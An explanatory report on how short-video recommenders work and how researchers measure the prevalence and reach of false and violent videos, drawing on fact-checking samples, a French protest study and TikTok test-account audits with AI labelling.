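# False and violent videos in short-video feeds: how often people see them, and the evidence on harm to minority users

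## How a short-video feed works and how exposure is measured

Short-video apps fill a phone's screen with one clip at a time, often less than a minute long, and users swipe to see the next. The best-known services are TikTok, Instagram Reels, YouTube Shorts and Douyin. The Chinese company ByteDance launched Douyin in mainland China in September 2016 and a similar app, TikTok, in other countries a year later (Boeker and Urman, *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, 2022). Instagram and YouTube then added feeds of the same kind. A recommender system, software that ranks items for each user by predicted interest, picks the next video in each of these feeds. TikTok calls its version the For You feed.

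Estimates of how many videos in these feeds are false or violent differ widely, and researchers also disagree about whether members of minority groups see more of them and what harm follows. Much of the disagreement arises because one study counts uploaded videos, another counts views, and another counts people who remember seeing such videos.

### How the app picks the next video

An app cannot score millions of videos every time a user swipes, so it first narrows the selection. In its *Introduction to the TikTok recommendation system*, TikTok describes a pool of videos that have passed moderation. Automated systems and staff check each upload, remove videos that break the rules, and keep those they judge unsuitable for a broad audience out of the For You feed. The system then retrieves a large set of candidates for the user from this pool.

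Douyin published its method for this step in March 2025. According to TechNode (2025), one neural network turns what the app has recorded about a user into a list of numbers, and a second network does the same for each video. The closer the two lists are, the more likely the video is to move to the next step. The comparison uses only these numbers and does not require any understanding of the video's content.

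Next comes prediction. For each candidate, TikTok's system estimates how likely the user is to finish the video, skip it, like it, share it, comment on it, follow its author or mark it "Not interested", among other reactions. A formula then combines the estimates into one score. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), most platforms use something close to a weighted sum:

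score = (weight of action 1 × predicted probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × predicted probability of action 2) + …

The technology news site Pandaily reports that Douyin uses the same building block: the predicted probability of an action multiplied by the value the company puts on that action.

The weights affect which video the feed shows first. In an invented example, finishing a video has a weight of 1 and sharing it a weight of 5. A user has a 60% chance of finishing video A and a 1% chance of sharing it, so A scores 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. For video B, the chances are 30% and 8%, so B scores 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70 and goes first. If the company cuts the weight on sharing to 3, A goes first. TikTok lists the reactions it predicts but not the weights.

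The system sorts the candidates by score, then replaces videos that are too similar to their neighbours, for example because they use the same sound. It also applies fixed rules, such as one that keeps videos by creators under 16 out of the feed.

A score of this kind measures expected reactions, so two videos with the same predicted reactions get the same score, even if one makes a false claim and the other a true one, or one shows a street fight and the other a football goal. TikTok says it screens for falsehood and violence mainly in moderation, before any scoring. A false or violent video therefore appears in a feed either because the rules allow it or because moderation missed it.

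The system uses the user's reactions to predict what to show next. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, distinguish explicit signals, such as a like, a follow, a search or a tap on "Not interested", from implicit ones, such as watching to the end or swiping away after a second. Every video produces implicit signals, whether or not the user means to send any. The system also uses other people's behaviour. If two users have both engaged with the same two videos, it may predict that one of them will like a third that the other liked. For new users with no history, TikTok starts from the interests they pick when they join (TikTok, 2023). A reaction may not affect the very next video, because TikTok's website loaded about 30 videos at a time when Boeker and Urman tested it in 2021, so a skip might change only a later batch. Experiments with controlled accounts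 can test how strongly each signal affects a feed.

In a feed built on followed accounts, the user's own list limits what can appear, and a person who tires of a topic can unfollow the people who post about it. TikTok has a separate Following feed that works this way. In the For You feed, a follow is only one signal among many, and most videos can come from strangers. Kaplan and colleagues point out that it is less clear how a user can get rid of a topic there. Exposure in this feed is also hard to study, because no two feeds are alike and researchers cannot tell what the app showed someone from the videos uploaded or the accounts that person follows.

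The system also changes over time. Fortune (2026) reported in January that ByteDance was placing TikTok's US business in a joint venture with non-Chinese investors. The venture will retrain, test and update the recommender on US user data, according to its announcement, published by the investment firm Silver Lake. Older studies of American feeds describe the system before these changes.

### What counts as false, as violent, and as a minority user

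False information means verifiably false or misleading claims, whether or not the poster meant to deceive. The European Union's code of conduct on disinformation reserves that term for falsehoods that people spread for profit or to deceive. Fact-checkers can seldom tell from a single post why somebody posted it. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), produced by a group of fact-checking organisations and researchers, therefore counts deliberate and innocent falsehoods together.

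Researchers disagree about whether misleading material with no false statements counts as false information. Science Feedback's fact-checkers give it a separate label, "borderline", if it supports a misleading narrative, and they label opinions that nobody can check "unverifiable". The Pulitzer Center describes a dispute over a factual news story about a man who died after a vaccination. The story made clear that the authorities had established no link, but one report criticized its headline for raising concern through its framing, and many social media users would have seen only the headline. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan objected to calling such a story misinformation. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) leaves open whether to judge each claim by itself or the narrative that many posts build together. A study that takes the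 broader view on either question will report more false information from the same feed.

Recognisable satire is not false information, and Science Feedback classes it as "irrelevant" and excludes it from the calculation. When someone reposts a joke without its context, viewers may take it as a serious claim, and a coder has to decide what the clip implies.

A video that shows a false claim to debunk it does not count either, since the video as a whole denies the claim. But a creator may play ten seconds of the original clip before answering it, and a viewer who swipes away at that point sees only the false claim. Coders can also overcount by treating the rebuttal as a false video. Any method that relies on keyword searches or captions alone carries this risk, because the rebuttal and the original share most of their words.

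Violent content covers videos that show, threaten or encourage physical violence. This includes news footage, such as the shelling of a city, whatever the reason for showing it. Some studies exclude news, which should by itself make their figures lower. Threats count even if no violence follows. For example, Science Feedback describes a TikTok video that uses a derogatory term for Muslim immigrants and shows someone handling a knife in case "one approaches". The fact-checkers labelled it "abusive" because it contained no false claim, so their count of false information omits it, although it is clearly violent content. Old war footage with a new, false caption belongs in both counts.

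Many studies give a single figure for "harmful" content instead of reporting false or violent videos separately. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, took thirteen categories from TikTok's rules and counted a video as harmful if it fit any of them. Violence is spread over several categories, including graphic content, physical abuse, and harassment with violent threats. Misinformation shares a category with spam and fake engagement. The list also includes gambling, nudity, alcohol and extreme dieting. Readers can't work out from such a total what share of videos is violent or false.

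Minority users are people who belong to a racial, ethnic, religious, sexual or gender minority. The term does not mean minors, though many studies of exposure concern teenagers. Which groups are minorities depends on the country. Muslims, for example, are a minority in France but the majority in Indonesia. TikTok's list of the signals it uses to recommend videos includes region, language and viewing behaviour but not ethnicity, religion or sexuality, though the company says the list is not exhaustive. Researchers mostly have to ask people which groups they belong to, or build accounts that imitate a group's interests.

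### Prevalence: a share of which videos?

Prevalence is the share of a stated set of videos, or of views, that are false or violent. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, set out two versions:

restricted prevalence = false ÷ (false + credible + unverifiable)

total prevalence = false ÷ all labelled posts

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 videos, 30 are false, 100 are credible, 50 are unverifiable, 20 are borderline or abusive, and the other 800 are dances, recipes and sport. Restricted prevalence is the false share of the false, credible and unverifiable videos, which is 30 out of 180, or about 17%. Total prevalence is the false share of all 1,000 videos, or 3%. A headline could correctly report either figure.

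If the sample came from a search, even total prevalence does not measure the share of false videos in a real feed. Science Feedback collected TikTok videos with keywords on the war in Ukraine, climate, health, migration and national politics, then removed irrelevant posts before drawing its sample. Its figures describe what people see on those subjects, which is worth measuring, but not the chance that the next video in a feed is false. Its "discoverability" measure, the false share of results when someone searches for terms tied to disinformation, is even further from what a feed shows.

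A study must also choose between counting videos and counting views. If one false video has a million views and 99 accurate ones have a thousand each, 1% of the videos are false, but the false video gets 91% of the views. Science Feedback weights its sample by views, so a video with a million views is 100 times as likely to be included as one with 10,000.

All such estimates have some error, which Amarasinghe and colleagues separate into three sources: chance in sampling, disagreement among fact-checkers, and the choice of keywords. To estimate the error from keyword choice, they randomly redraw the keyword list hundreds of times, with some words repeated and others missing, and recalculate prevalence each time. Many published figures include a margin of error for sampling only.

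### Reach: how many people see at least one

Reach is the share of people who saw at least one false or violent video in a stated period. It depends on prevalence and on how many videos people watch. The usual figure for short-video users, a median of 89.9 videos a day, comes from *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024), which is based on the viewing records of 347 TikTok users from July 2020 to February 2022. A quarter of the users averaged fewer than 40.7 videos a day and a quarter more than 170.3. The users were paid volunteers, nearly all of them under 35, and just over half of those who gave a location lived in Africa, so the median is a rough guide to other populations. The records list every video that a user started, including those skipped at once. This fits the usual meaning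 of exposure, which is that the app showed the person the video, whether or not they watched to the end or believed it.

A user who watches 90 videos a day sees 630 a week. If a share *p* of videos is violent and each video is an independent draw, the chance of seeing at least one violent video in *n* videos is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of videos are violent, the chance over a week is 1 − 0.99⁶³⁰, or 99.8%. If 0.1% are violent, it is about 47%. The table also covers lighter and heavier viewers from the same records.

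| Videos a day | Videos a week | Weekly reach if 1% are violent | Weekly reach if 0.1% are violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.7 | 285 | 94% | 25% |
| 90 | 630 | 99.8% | 47% |
| 170.3 | 1,192 | over 99.9% | 70% |

A feed in which 1% of videos are violent can still show violence to nearly every user each week. At that rate, the typical user sees about six violent videos a week. Reach counts the users who saw at least one, so someone who saw one violent video counts the same as someone who saw sixty.

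Treating videos as independent draws is convenient but unrealistic, because a recommender that responds to what each person watches will send more of a subject to some users than to others, and violent news comes in bursts. Suppose that 9.1% of videos are violent in the feeds of a tenth of users, and 0.1% in everyone else's. The average is still 1%, but weekly reach falls from 99.8% to about 52%, because users in the larger group each have only a 47% chance of seeing a violent video that week. Users in the smaller group each see about 57 violent videos a week and together account for 91% of all violent views. For a given average, clustering always lowers reach and raises the number of violent videos seen by the users who do get them. The average over all users can therefore be low even when a small group, which may or may not be a minority group, sees violence every day.

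The main kinds of evidence each measure a different part of this:

- Samples of public videos count the false or violent share of posts on some topic or hashtag, sometimes weighted by views.
- Test accounts, which researchers set up and often automate, count what an app shows to a viewer who follows a script.
- Data donation, in which users request their own viewing records from a platform and hand them to researchers, counts what the app showed to real people who volunteered.
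- Experiments change the feed for a randomly chosen group of users and count the difference between that group and the rest.
- Surveys count people who recall seeing false or violent videos, which is reach as filtered by memory and by each person's idea of what is false or violent.
- Studies of harm count outcomes such as distress, changed beliefs or attacks, and then have to connect them to what people saw.

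## False and violent videos in samples of public posts

Public videos are the easiest evidence to collect in bulk because researchers don't have to recruit users or run accounts. Science Feedback leads SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a European project that samples public posts. Its report *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) covers 17 March to 13 April 2025, and its *Second Measurement* covers October 2025. Both include posts from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

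### How SIMODS draws its samples

The European Union's Digital Services Act allows researchers to ask large platforms for public data. The consortium asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, and only LinkedIn supplied one. It searched the other five using about 100 keywords per language on five contested topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics.

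Half of the keywords are neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants". The rest are ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or closely tied to false claims, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers tested each term before adopting it and, according to Science Feedback, dropped an ambiguous or misinformation-related term if its first 20 results contained no viral false post. About half of the terms on the list had therefore already returned viral false posts.

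The October search returned about 3.3 million posts, including 106,722 TikTok videos. A language model filtered out celebrity gossip, sport and other irrelevant material, using transcripts for videos. The researchers then drew 500 posts per platform and country, weighted by views, so the results are shares of views rather than uploads. The 2,000 TikTok videos in the October sample were less than 2% of those collected but had 24% of the views (604 million of 2.5 billion).

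Weighting also reduces the influence of each platform's search engine. Even if TikTok's search ranks false videos low, a very popular false video still has a good chance of entering the sample. But a public view count is a worldwide total that does not show where viewers live or whether they reached the video through the For You feed, a search or a link from a friend.

In each country, one fact-checker labelled every post and a second independently labelled a fifth of them. In October the two agreed on 85% of the posts they both labelled. Many of their disagreements were over whether a post was credible or unverifiable, which does not affect the main result because both labels count equally in the denominator.

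### The results for spring and October 2025

The main figure is restricted prevalence, which is the number of false posts as a percentage of all posts that are false, credible or unverifiable. On TikTok it rose from about 20% in spring to 25% in October (margin of error 22.6% to 27.5%). The table also shows what Science Feedback calls "problematic" content, which includes borderline and abusive posts as well as false ones.

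| Platform | False, spring | False, October | "Problematic", spring | "Problematic", October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% | 34% | 43% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% | 27% | 34% |
| YouTube | 8% | 12% | 22% | 27% |
| X | 11% | 11% | 32% | 32% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% | 19% | 16% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | 8% | 4% |

Only the TikTok row describes a short-video app. The YouTube figures combine Shorts with longer videos, and the Instagram figures combine Reels with photos and other posts. The Instagram data also come from a research tool that covers only accounts with a verified badge or at least 25,000 followers. Science Feedback describes no such cut-off for TikTok, so differences in the accounts sampled could explain part of the gap between the two platforms.

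The rise on TikTok may be real, or it may come from a change in how the researchers found videos. Science Feedback reports a notable increase in false posts only on TikTok and YouTube, which are also the two platforms that gave the consortium access to their research interfaces between the measurements. In October the researchers merged the data from these interfaces with the results of their own searches.

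The estimate for TikTok rose in Spain from 8% in spring to about 17% in October, but fell in France from 43% to about 39%. The combined 25% is not an average for European users, because each country contributes the same number of posts regardless of its population.

### What the 43% includes

A reader could take the 43% to mean that nearly half of TikTok is false or violent. It means neither. Science Feedback adds borderline and abusive posts to both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

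problematic share = (false + borderline + abusive) ÷ (false + borderline + abusive + credible + unverifiable)

Science Feedback also reports that false and borderline posts together come to 40.5% when abusive posts are left out. Based on these ratios, of every 100 TikTok videos in this larger set, about 19 are false, 20 are borderline, 4 or 5 are abusive, and 57 are credible or unverifiable. The false share is 19% here instead of 25% because the denominator is larger.

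Most of the increase from 25% to 43% thus comes from borderline videos. Science Feedback includes them because earlier research found that accurate but deceptive posts can cause more vaccine hesitancy than outright falsehoods, since more people see them. That is a good reason to measure them, but labelling them requires judging what a video suggests. The abusive category includes insults and spam as well as incitement to harmful behaviour, so it doesn't show how common violent videos are.

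Science Feedback also points out that TikTok had more problematic content (43%) than credible content (24%) in October. The remaining third was unverifiable, mostly opinion and commentary, so the comparison leaves out a large part of what people watch on these subjects.

### How much the keywords matter

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who belong to the consortium, applied their keyword test to the spring data. They estimated the share of false videos on TikTok at 20.1%, with a range of 17.9% to 22.6% when they allowed only for chance in sampling. When they also redrew the keywords at random, the range widened to between 12.6% and 25.5%. Correcting for disagreement among fact-checkers moved the estimate only slightly, to 20.8%, and hardly changed the width of the range.

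For single countries the keywords matter even more:

| TikTok, spring 2025 | False share | Range from sampling alone | Range with redrawn keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 43.1% | 37.5–48.9% | 23.0–52.9% |
| Slovakia | 18.8% | 14.7–23.7% | 4.9–26.5% |
| Spain | 8.0% | 5.4–11.7% | 0–15.9% |
| Poland | 7.6% | 4.8–11.9% | 0–19.2% |

TikTok's estimate was higher than those of the other platforms in every version of the analysis, though its wider range overlaps slightly with Facebook's (10.1% to 13.8%). The researchers could not run the test properly for Facebook because they had no record of which keyword had found each post, and this is the only reason Facebook's range did not widen.

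The wide range also makes the comparison between spring and October less certain, since October's 25% lies just inside the spring range. However, the consortium used the same keyword approach both times, so if the keyword list inflates the false share, it probably does so in both measurements. That would make the change between them more reliable than either level.

Redrawing the keywords shows how much the result depends on individual words, but not what a list of neutral words would have found. Every new list comes from the same 100 or so terms and, on average, is still half neutral terms and half other terms. Suppose, in an invented example, that false videos get 10% of the views found through neutral terms and 40% of those found through the other terms. If each half of the list supplies half of the views, the overall rate is 25%. If the neutral terms supply 80% of the views, it is 16%.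 Outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth, because the platforms' data rules prevent the researchers from publishing which keyword found which post.

The false share depends as much on which posts are counted as on the keywords. Of the relevant TikTok posts that fact-checkers labelled in spring, 20.1% were false. Including the irrelevant posts that the filter had missed lowers the share to 11.2% overall, and from 43.1% to 25.9% in France. Converting even these lower figures to a share of the whole feed requires records of what real users see.

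### Health claims, migration and differences between countries

Health accounted for 42.8% of all false posts in the October sample, followed by the war in Ukraine at about 23%, national politics at 12%, migration at 7.7% and climate at 6.4%. About 80% of the false posts on Instagram were about health, compared with about half on TikTok and Facebook. Without the health posts, Instagram's already low rate would be based on very few false posts.

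The most common false claim in the whole sample was that diet, natural products or folk remedies can treat major diseases, for example that lemon detoxifies the body or that essential oils cure cancer. Claims that conventional medicine is useless or harmful came second, and claims that vaccines are dangerous came third. Much of the false information therefore looked more like lifestyle advice than political propaganda.

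These percentages are shares of all false posts, so they do not measure how often health videos are false. Health could lead the list because health videos are especially unreliable or because people watch so many of them. The share of health videos that a study finds to be false also depends on its search terms. Science Feedback treats "Covid-19" as neutral and "vaccine side effects" as ambiguous, because both doctors and people spreading false claims use the second phrase. A study that searched only for "vaccine side effects" would probably find a higher share of false videos than one that searched for "Covid-19", although both could describe their subject as Covid videos.

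Migration made up about 10% of the false posts on TikTok and 16% on X. The most common story was that immigration is a coordinated plot to replace native populations. Another false claim in the sample was that most migrants coming to Spain are criminals. The TikTok figures imply that false posts about migration were about 2.5% of the false, credible and unverifiable posts on the five topics. Public view counts do not show whether members of the minorities in such videos see them more or less often than other people do.

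The consortium translated most keywords identically, so different search terms are unlikely to explain all of the gap between France and the other countries. But each country had its own fact-checking team. Science Feedback corrects for the first fact-checker's errors separately in each country, using a final label that the same national team agreed on, so the correction would not remove any difference in strictness between teams.

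### Accounts that repeatedly post false claims

Science Feedback also compared accounts that had shared at least two false posts with accounts that almost always posted credible information. On TikTok, the low-credibility accounts received about 27 likes, comments and shares per post for every 1,000 followers, compared with 12.7 for the high-credibility accounts. Science Feedback calls this ratio the "misinformation premium". It was about 2 on TikTok, 11 on YouTube and 10 on X.

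Science Feedback interprets the premium as a sign that recommender systems amplify misleading content, but this evidence is weak for TikTok. When the researchers compared TikTok accounts with similar numbers of followers, the premium remained only among the largest quarter, those with more than 360,000 followers. Credible accounts on TikTok also gained followers faster, at 4.3% a month compared with 1.6% for low-credibility accounts.

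The ratio of reactions to followers cannot distinguish a post that the system showed to many people from one that drew strong reactions from those who saw it. On TikTok, follower count is also a poorer guide to a post's expected audience than it would be in a feed of followed accounts, because most of a video's viewers may be strangers. An experiment that changes the ranking while keeping the available posts the same can test amplification more directly.

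### False videos made with AI

In October the fact-checkers also looked for AI-generated images or video in each false post. They found some in 24% of the false posts on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and none on LinkedIn. About 6% of the TikTok posts in the main denominator were therefore both false and at least partly AI-generated (24% of the 25% that were false).

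Health was again the largest subject, accounting for 57% of the AI-generated false posts on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. In one YouTube video, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" in a white coat claimed that honey raises testosterone. Some studies have explored the effect in rats, but there is no solid evidence for it in people. The channel earned advertising money and posted only AI-generated videos of the same invented doctor. This video had 61,700 views and no AI label when the researchers checked it.

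Across all platforms, only 16.5% of the AI-generated false posts had a visible label from the platform or the creator. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These are probably each platform's labelled posts as a share of all the AI-generated false posts in the study, because they add up to almost exactly the overall figure. Science Feedback presents them as rates on each platform, but an overall rate cannot be higher than the rate on every platform. If they are shares of the total, the labelling rate on TikTok itself was higher than 14%.

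TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated scenes, and it shows the label on the video itself. YouTube puts its label in the description, and Meta puts its label in a menu that the user has to open. A viewer swiping through a feed would easily miss either one.

The fact-checkers identified AI material by eye, so they probably missed the most convincing examples, and they did not try to identify AI-written text. They also looked for AI material only in the false posts, not in credible ones, so the figures cannot show whether AI-generated videos are more likely to be false than others.

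### Violence in French protest videos

SIMODS has no separate category for violence. A study of protests in France in autumn 2026 does, and its results depend heavily on what counts as violent. Students blockaded several hundred high schools on 1 and 2 October, and on 17 October between 550,000 and 800,000 people joined demonstrations, some of which led to major clashes. According to *TikTok a-t-il vraiment attisé les violences ?* (2026), published by CNRS, the French national research organisation, the prime minister asked telecom operators on 22 October to prepare to suspend TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat. The government did not carry out the suspension.

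*Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (Guinaudeau, Guinaudeau and Subtil, 2026) examined 964,000 public videos about the protests, posted from France between 1 September and 29 October. The videos had 16 billion views and 4.5 million comments. According to the full French note, *Violences sur TikTok* (2026), from the economic research centre CEPREMAP, the protests were the subject of about 1% of all videos posted from France in that period. The researchers used generative AI models to help analyse the videos and comments.

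Videos showing violence received 14% of the views, compared with 32% for videos about protesters' demands, 31% for humour, 28% for anger, and 26% for joy, pride or hope. The shares add up to more than 100% because a video can belong to several categories. Videos explicitly calling for violence received at most 0.11% of views on any day. Before the demonstrations of 17 October, they had received about 100,000 views in total, compared with 7.5 million for videos saying where or when to meet.

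News media posted few of the videos but received most of the views of violent ones. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Type of account | Share of videos | Share of all views | Share of views of violent videos | Violent share of its own views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News media | 1.6% | 19% | 56% | about 41% |
| Small creators (under 50,000 followers) | 87% | 48% | 22% | about 6% |
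| Others, such as influencers and anonymous pages | 11% | 33% | 22% | about 9% |

The share of TikTok views that went to violence depends on which accounts are included and what counts as violence. The researchers' figure was 14%. If they had left out all news media, violence would have had about 8% of the remaining views. If they had counted only explicit calls for violence, the share would have been less than a hundredth of the 14% they reported.

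The rate of violent content is a poor measure of harm because it gives the same weight to a news report on a clash and a video that urges people to start one. News footage can still frighten or distress viewers, but it can also warn them to avoid a dangerous street. Researchers have to measure how the footage affects viewers to find out which happens.

The comments offer a little evidence of how viewers reacted. Under videos showing violence, 20.6% of comments condemned the acts and 2.2% celebrated them. But most did neither, and people who comment may differ from the many more who only watch. Explicit calls for violence made up 0.27% of all comments, or about 12,000.

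Guinaudeau and colleagues also tested whether violence brings a video more views by comparing each account's violent videos with its other videos, adjusting for the day of posting. Violent videos had 34% fewer views among small creators but 40% more among news media. This is evidence against the idea that TikTok promotes violent images generally. The comparison does not isolate the recommender's effect, because news media may have shown violence mostly when they covered the biggest events, which would have drawn large audiences anyway.

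The researchers found no sign of large-scale foreign interference. Videos labelled as AI had less than 3% of the views, but the share for all AI-generated videos is probably higher if creators and platforms labelled as few of them as they did in the SIMODS sample. The figure for calls to violence may also be too low, because it excludes any videos that TikTok removed before the researchers could collect them.

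The 14% is also an average over all views of protest videos, and public view counts cannot show how unevenly views of the violent ones were spread across users. Guinaudeau and colleagues say their results do not rule out effects of personalised recommendations, and they have asked TikTok users to donate their viewing histories.

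## What new test accounts are shown

Researchers can record which videos the recommender system picks by registering new accounts, letting a script scroll and saving every video that appears. They cannot learn this from samples of public posts. A new account has no viewing history, so TikTok can choose its videos based only on what the script does and on signals such as the account's stated age, language and location.

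Saffari and Pierri (2026) used this method to collect 36,971 TikTok videos in France, Italy and Sweden for *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*.

### Harmful content in France, Italy and Sweden

The researchers ran 36 accounts, three for each combination of country and stated age (13, 16, 19 or 40). Between 30 December 2025 and 11 January 2026, they used the accounts only to scroll. Between 13 and 19 April 2026, they used them to scroll briefly, search for terms related to harmful content, and scroll again.

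Gemini 2.5 Flash, an AI model from Google, then labelled a sample of the videos as harmful or not harmful. For each video, the model was given eight still frames, the caption, a transcript of the sound and definitions of 13 categories of harmful content based on TikTok's rules. About 5,200 of the labels were usable. Each winter rate in the table comes from about 150 videos, so it has a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 7 or 8 percentage points. The April feed rates come from about 100 videos each.

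| Country and stated age | Feed, winter | Part of the winter rate that TikTok bans at all ages | Feed, April, before searching | Search results, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 13 | 24.5% | 12.2 points | 9.5% | 41.5% |
| France, 16 | 23.4% | 6.5 | 18.9% | 49.2% |
| France, 19 | 22.5% | 5.5 | 6.7% | 50.4% |
| France, 40 | 22.6% | 9.2 | 21.8% | 55.6% |
| Italy, 13 | 27.9% | 10.7 | 44.2% | 43.1% |
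| Italy, 16 | 43.0% | 9.7 | 34.4% | 45.7% |
| Italy, 19 | 48.6% | 2.7 | 6.9% | 50.4% |
| Italy, 40 | 37.2% | 10.5 | 7.5% | 49.2% |
| Sweden, 13 | 23.7% | 15.1 | 12.5% | 36.7% |
| Sweden, 16 | 35.7% | 14.6 | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Sweden, 19 | 38.4% | 10.5 | 23.2% | 34.6% |
| Sweden, 40 | 30.0% | 5.5 | 11.1% | 43.7% |

Between 35% and 56% of the videos in search results were harmful. Each account searched for 21 terms in the local language, such as the words for "blood", "casino" and "lose weight". In ten of the twelve combinations, the share of harmful videos was 1.5 to 7.5 times as high in the search results as in the feed just before. The exceptions were the Italian accounts aged 13 and 16, whose feeds already had high rates. People who search for harmful content can expect to find it, but Saffari and Pierri saw no warnings or blocks, even for accounts aged 13.

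After the searches, the feed returned to within a few points of its earlier rate. The test was short, since after searching each account scrolled through only about a dozen videos a day.

Much of the total is material that TikTok restricts only for minors, such as gambling and sexually suggestive videos. The Italian 19-year-old accounts had the highest winter rate, 48.6%, but only 2.7 percentage points came from categories that TikTok bans for everyone. The Swedish 13-year-old accounts had half that total rate but more than five times as much banned content.

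The rates also differ greatly between winter and April, although the accounts and the labelling method were the same, so one week's rate is a poor guide to another's. The rate fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, most sharply for the Italian 19-year-olds, from 48.6% to 6.9%. Italy had the highest rate at every age in winter, but only at 13 and 16 in April. Session length may explain part of the change, because each account scrolled through more than 100 videos a day in winter, compared with about 11 to 17 before each day's searches in April. The recommender or the available videos may also have changed.

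### How much of the harmful content was violent or false

Sexually suggestive videos were the largest category in every country and age group. They accounted for 23.8 percentage points of Italy's overall winter rate of 39.0%, compared with 12.2 points in France and 15.8 in Sweden. Without them, the rate would be about 15% in Italy and 16% in Sweden. Italy's higher overall rate is therefore weak evidence that test accounts there were shown more violence or false information.

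Saffari and Pierri give category counts for 3,417 videos, which combine feed videos with search results. The categories closest to false and violent videos are "integrity and authenticity" and "shocking and graphic". The table shows these two and the largest categories.

| Gemini's category | Videos | Share of all 3,417 | Share of harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive | 490 | 14.3% | 40% |
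| Disordered eating and body image | 139 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Alcohol, tobacco and drugs | 116 | 3.4% | 9% |
| Shocking and graphic | 98 | 2.9% | 8% |
| Integrity and authenticity | 26 | 0.8% | 2% |
| All harmful categories | 1,236 | 36.2% | 100% |

About 3% of the videos were shocking or graphic, and fewer than 1% fell under the integrity category. Shocking videos probably made up a smaller share of the feed alone, because the search terms included "blood" and "fights". None of the search terms targeted false information.

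Neither category exactly matches violent content or false information. The first covers only extremely graphic, violent or disturbing videos, so it could include a natural disaster but leave out an ordinary street fight. The second covers misinformation only if it could cause significant harm. Gemini also classified each video without looking anything up, so it could easily miss a plausible false claim.

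The category labels are less reliable than the overall verdicts. In a test on 52 videos that both people and Gemini considered harmful, they chose the same main category for only 15. The number rises to 28 if it includes videos where Gemini's choice matched a second category chosen by people.

### How well the AI labels match human labels

To test Gemini, two native speakers in each country independently labelled 100 videos, then settled their disagreements together. Gemini gave usable labels for 290 of the 300 videos.

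| | People: harmful | People: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini: harmful | 52 | 24 |
| Gemini: not harmful | 48 | 166 |

Gemini agreed with people on 218 videos, or 75%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the videos were not harmful. A labeller that called every video harmless would agree with people on 190 of them, or 66%, without finding a single harmful one. A statistic called Cohen's kappa takes this into account by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

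kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

People labelled 34.5% of the videos harmful, and Gemini labelled 26.2% harmful. Labelling at random at these rates would produce agreement on 57.4% of the videos. They agreed on 75.2%, so kappa is (0.752 − 0.574) ÷ (1 − 0.574), or 0.42. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate".

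The human labellers didn't agree closely with each other either. Before they discussed their labels, their kappa was 0.54 overall, 0.65 in Italy and 0.42 in France. So Gemini did poorly partly because the task is difficult, since people disagree about what counts as sexually suggestive or dangerous.

When Saffari and Pierri gave Gemini the full video without its caption, the share of videos it labeled harmful rose by 3 to 12 percentage points, and its agreement with people was slightly lower, at 0.38. Gemini's safety filter blocked labeling of about 1% of the videos, especially those with nudity, which makes the totals slightly too low.

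### Correcting a rate for labelling errors

If researchers know how often a labeller makes mistakes, they can estimate the true rate from the observed one. Precision is the share of flagged videos that are really harmful. For Gemini it was 52 out of 76, or 68%. Recall is the share of harmful videos that the labeller flags, which was 52 out of 100, or 52%. One way to correct the rate is:

corrected rate = observed rate × precision ÷ recall

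Gemini flagged 23.4% of the videos in the winter feeds of the French 16-year-old accounts as harmful. About 68% of the videos it flags are really harmful, so it correctly flagged about 16% of all the videos in these feeds. It catches only 52% of harmful videos, so the true share of harmful videos is about 31%.

Saffari and Pierri apply this formula separately to each country, using rates that combine feeds and searches. In France, precision was 50% and recall 33%, so the correction multiplies every French rate by 1.5. After correction, the rate for the French 40-year-old accounts is higher than the Italian one instead of lower. But the French recall is based on only about 20 harmful videos, so the multiplier could be far off.

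The formula also assumes that precision is the same in every feed. In fact it falls when harmful videos are rare, because there are more harmless videos to flag by mistake. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more suitable method used at the image-sharing site Pinterest. It replaces precision with the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless videos that the labeller wrongly flags:

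corrected rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Gemini flagged 24 of the 190 harmless videos in the test, a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. The table applies both formulas to some of the feed rates, using the error rates for all three countries combined.

| Feed | Observed rate | Corrected with precision and recall | Corrected with recall and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
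| Italy, 19, April | 6.9% | 9% | below zero |
| France, 16, winter | 23.4% | 31% | 27% |
| Italy, all ages, winter | 39.0% | 51% | 67% |
| Italy, 19, winter | 48.6% | 64% | 91% |

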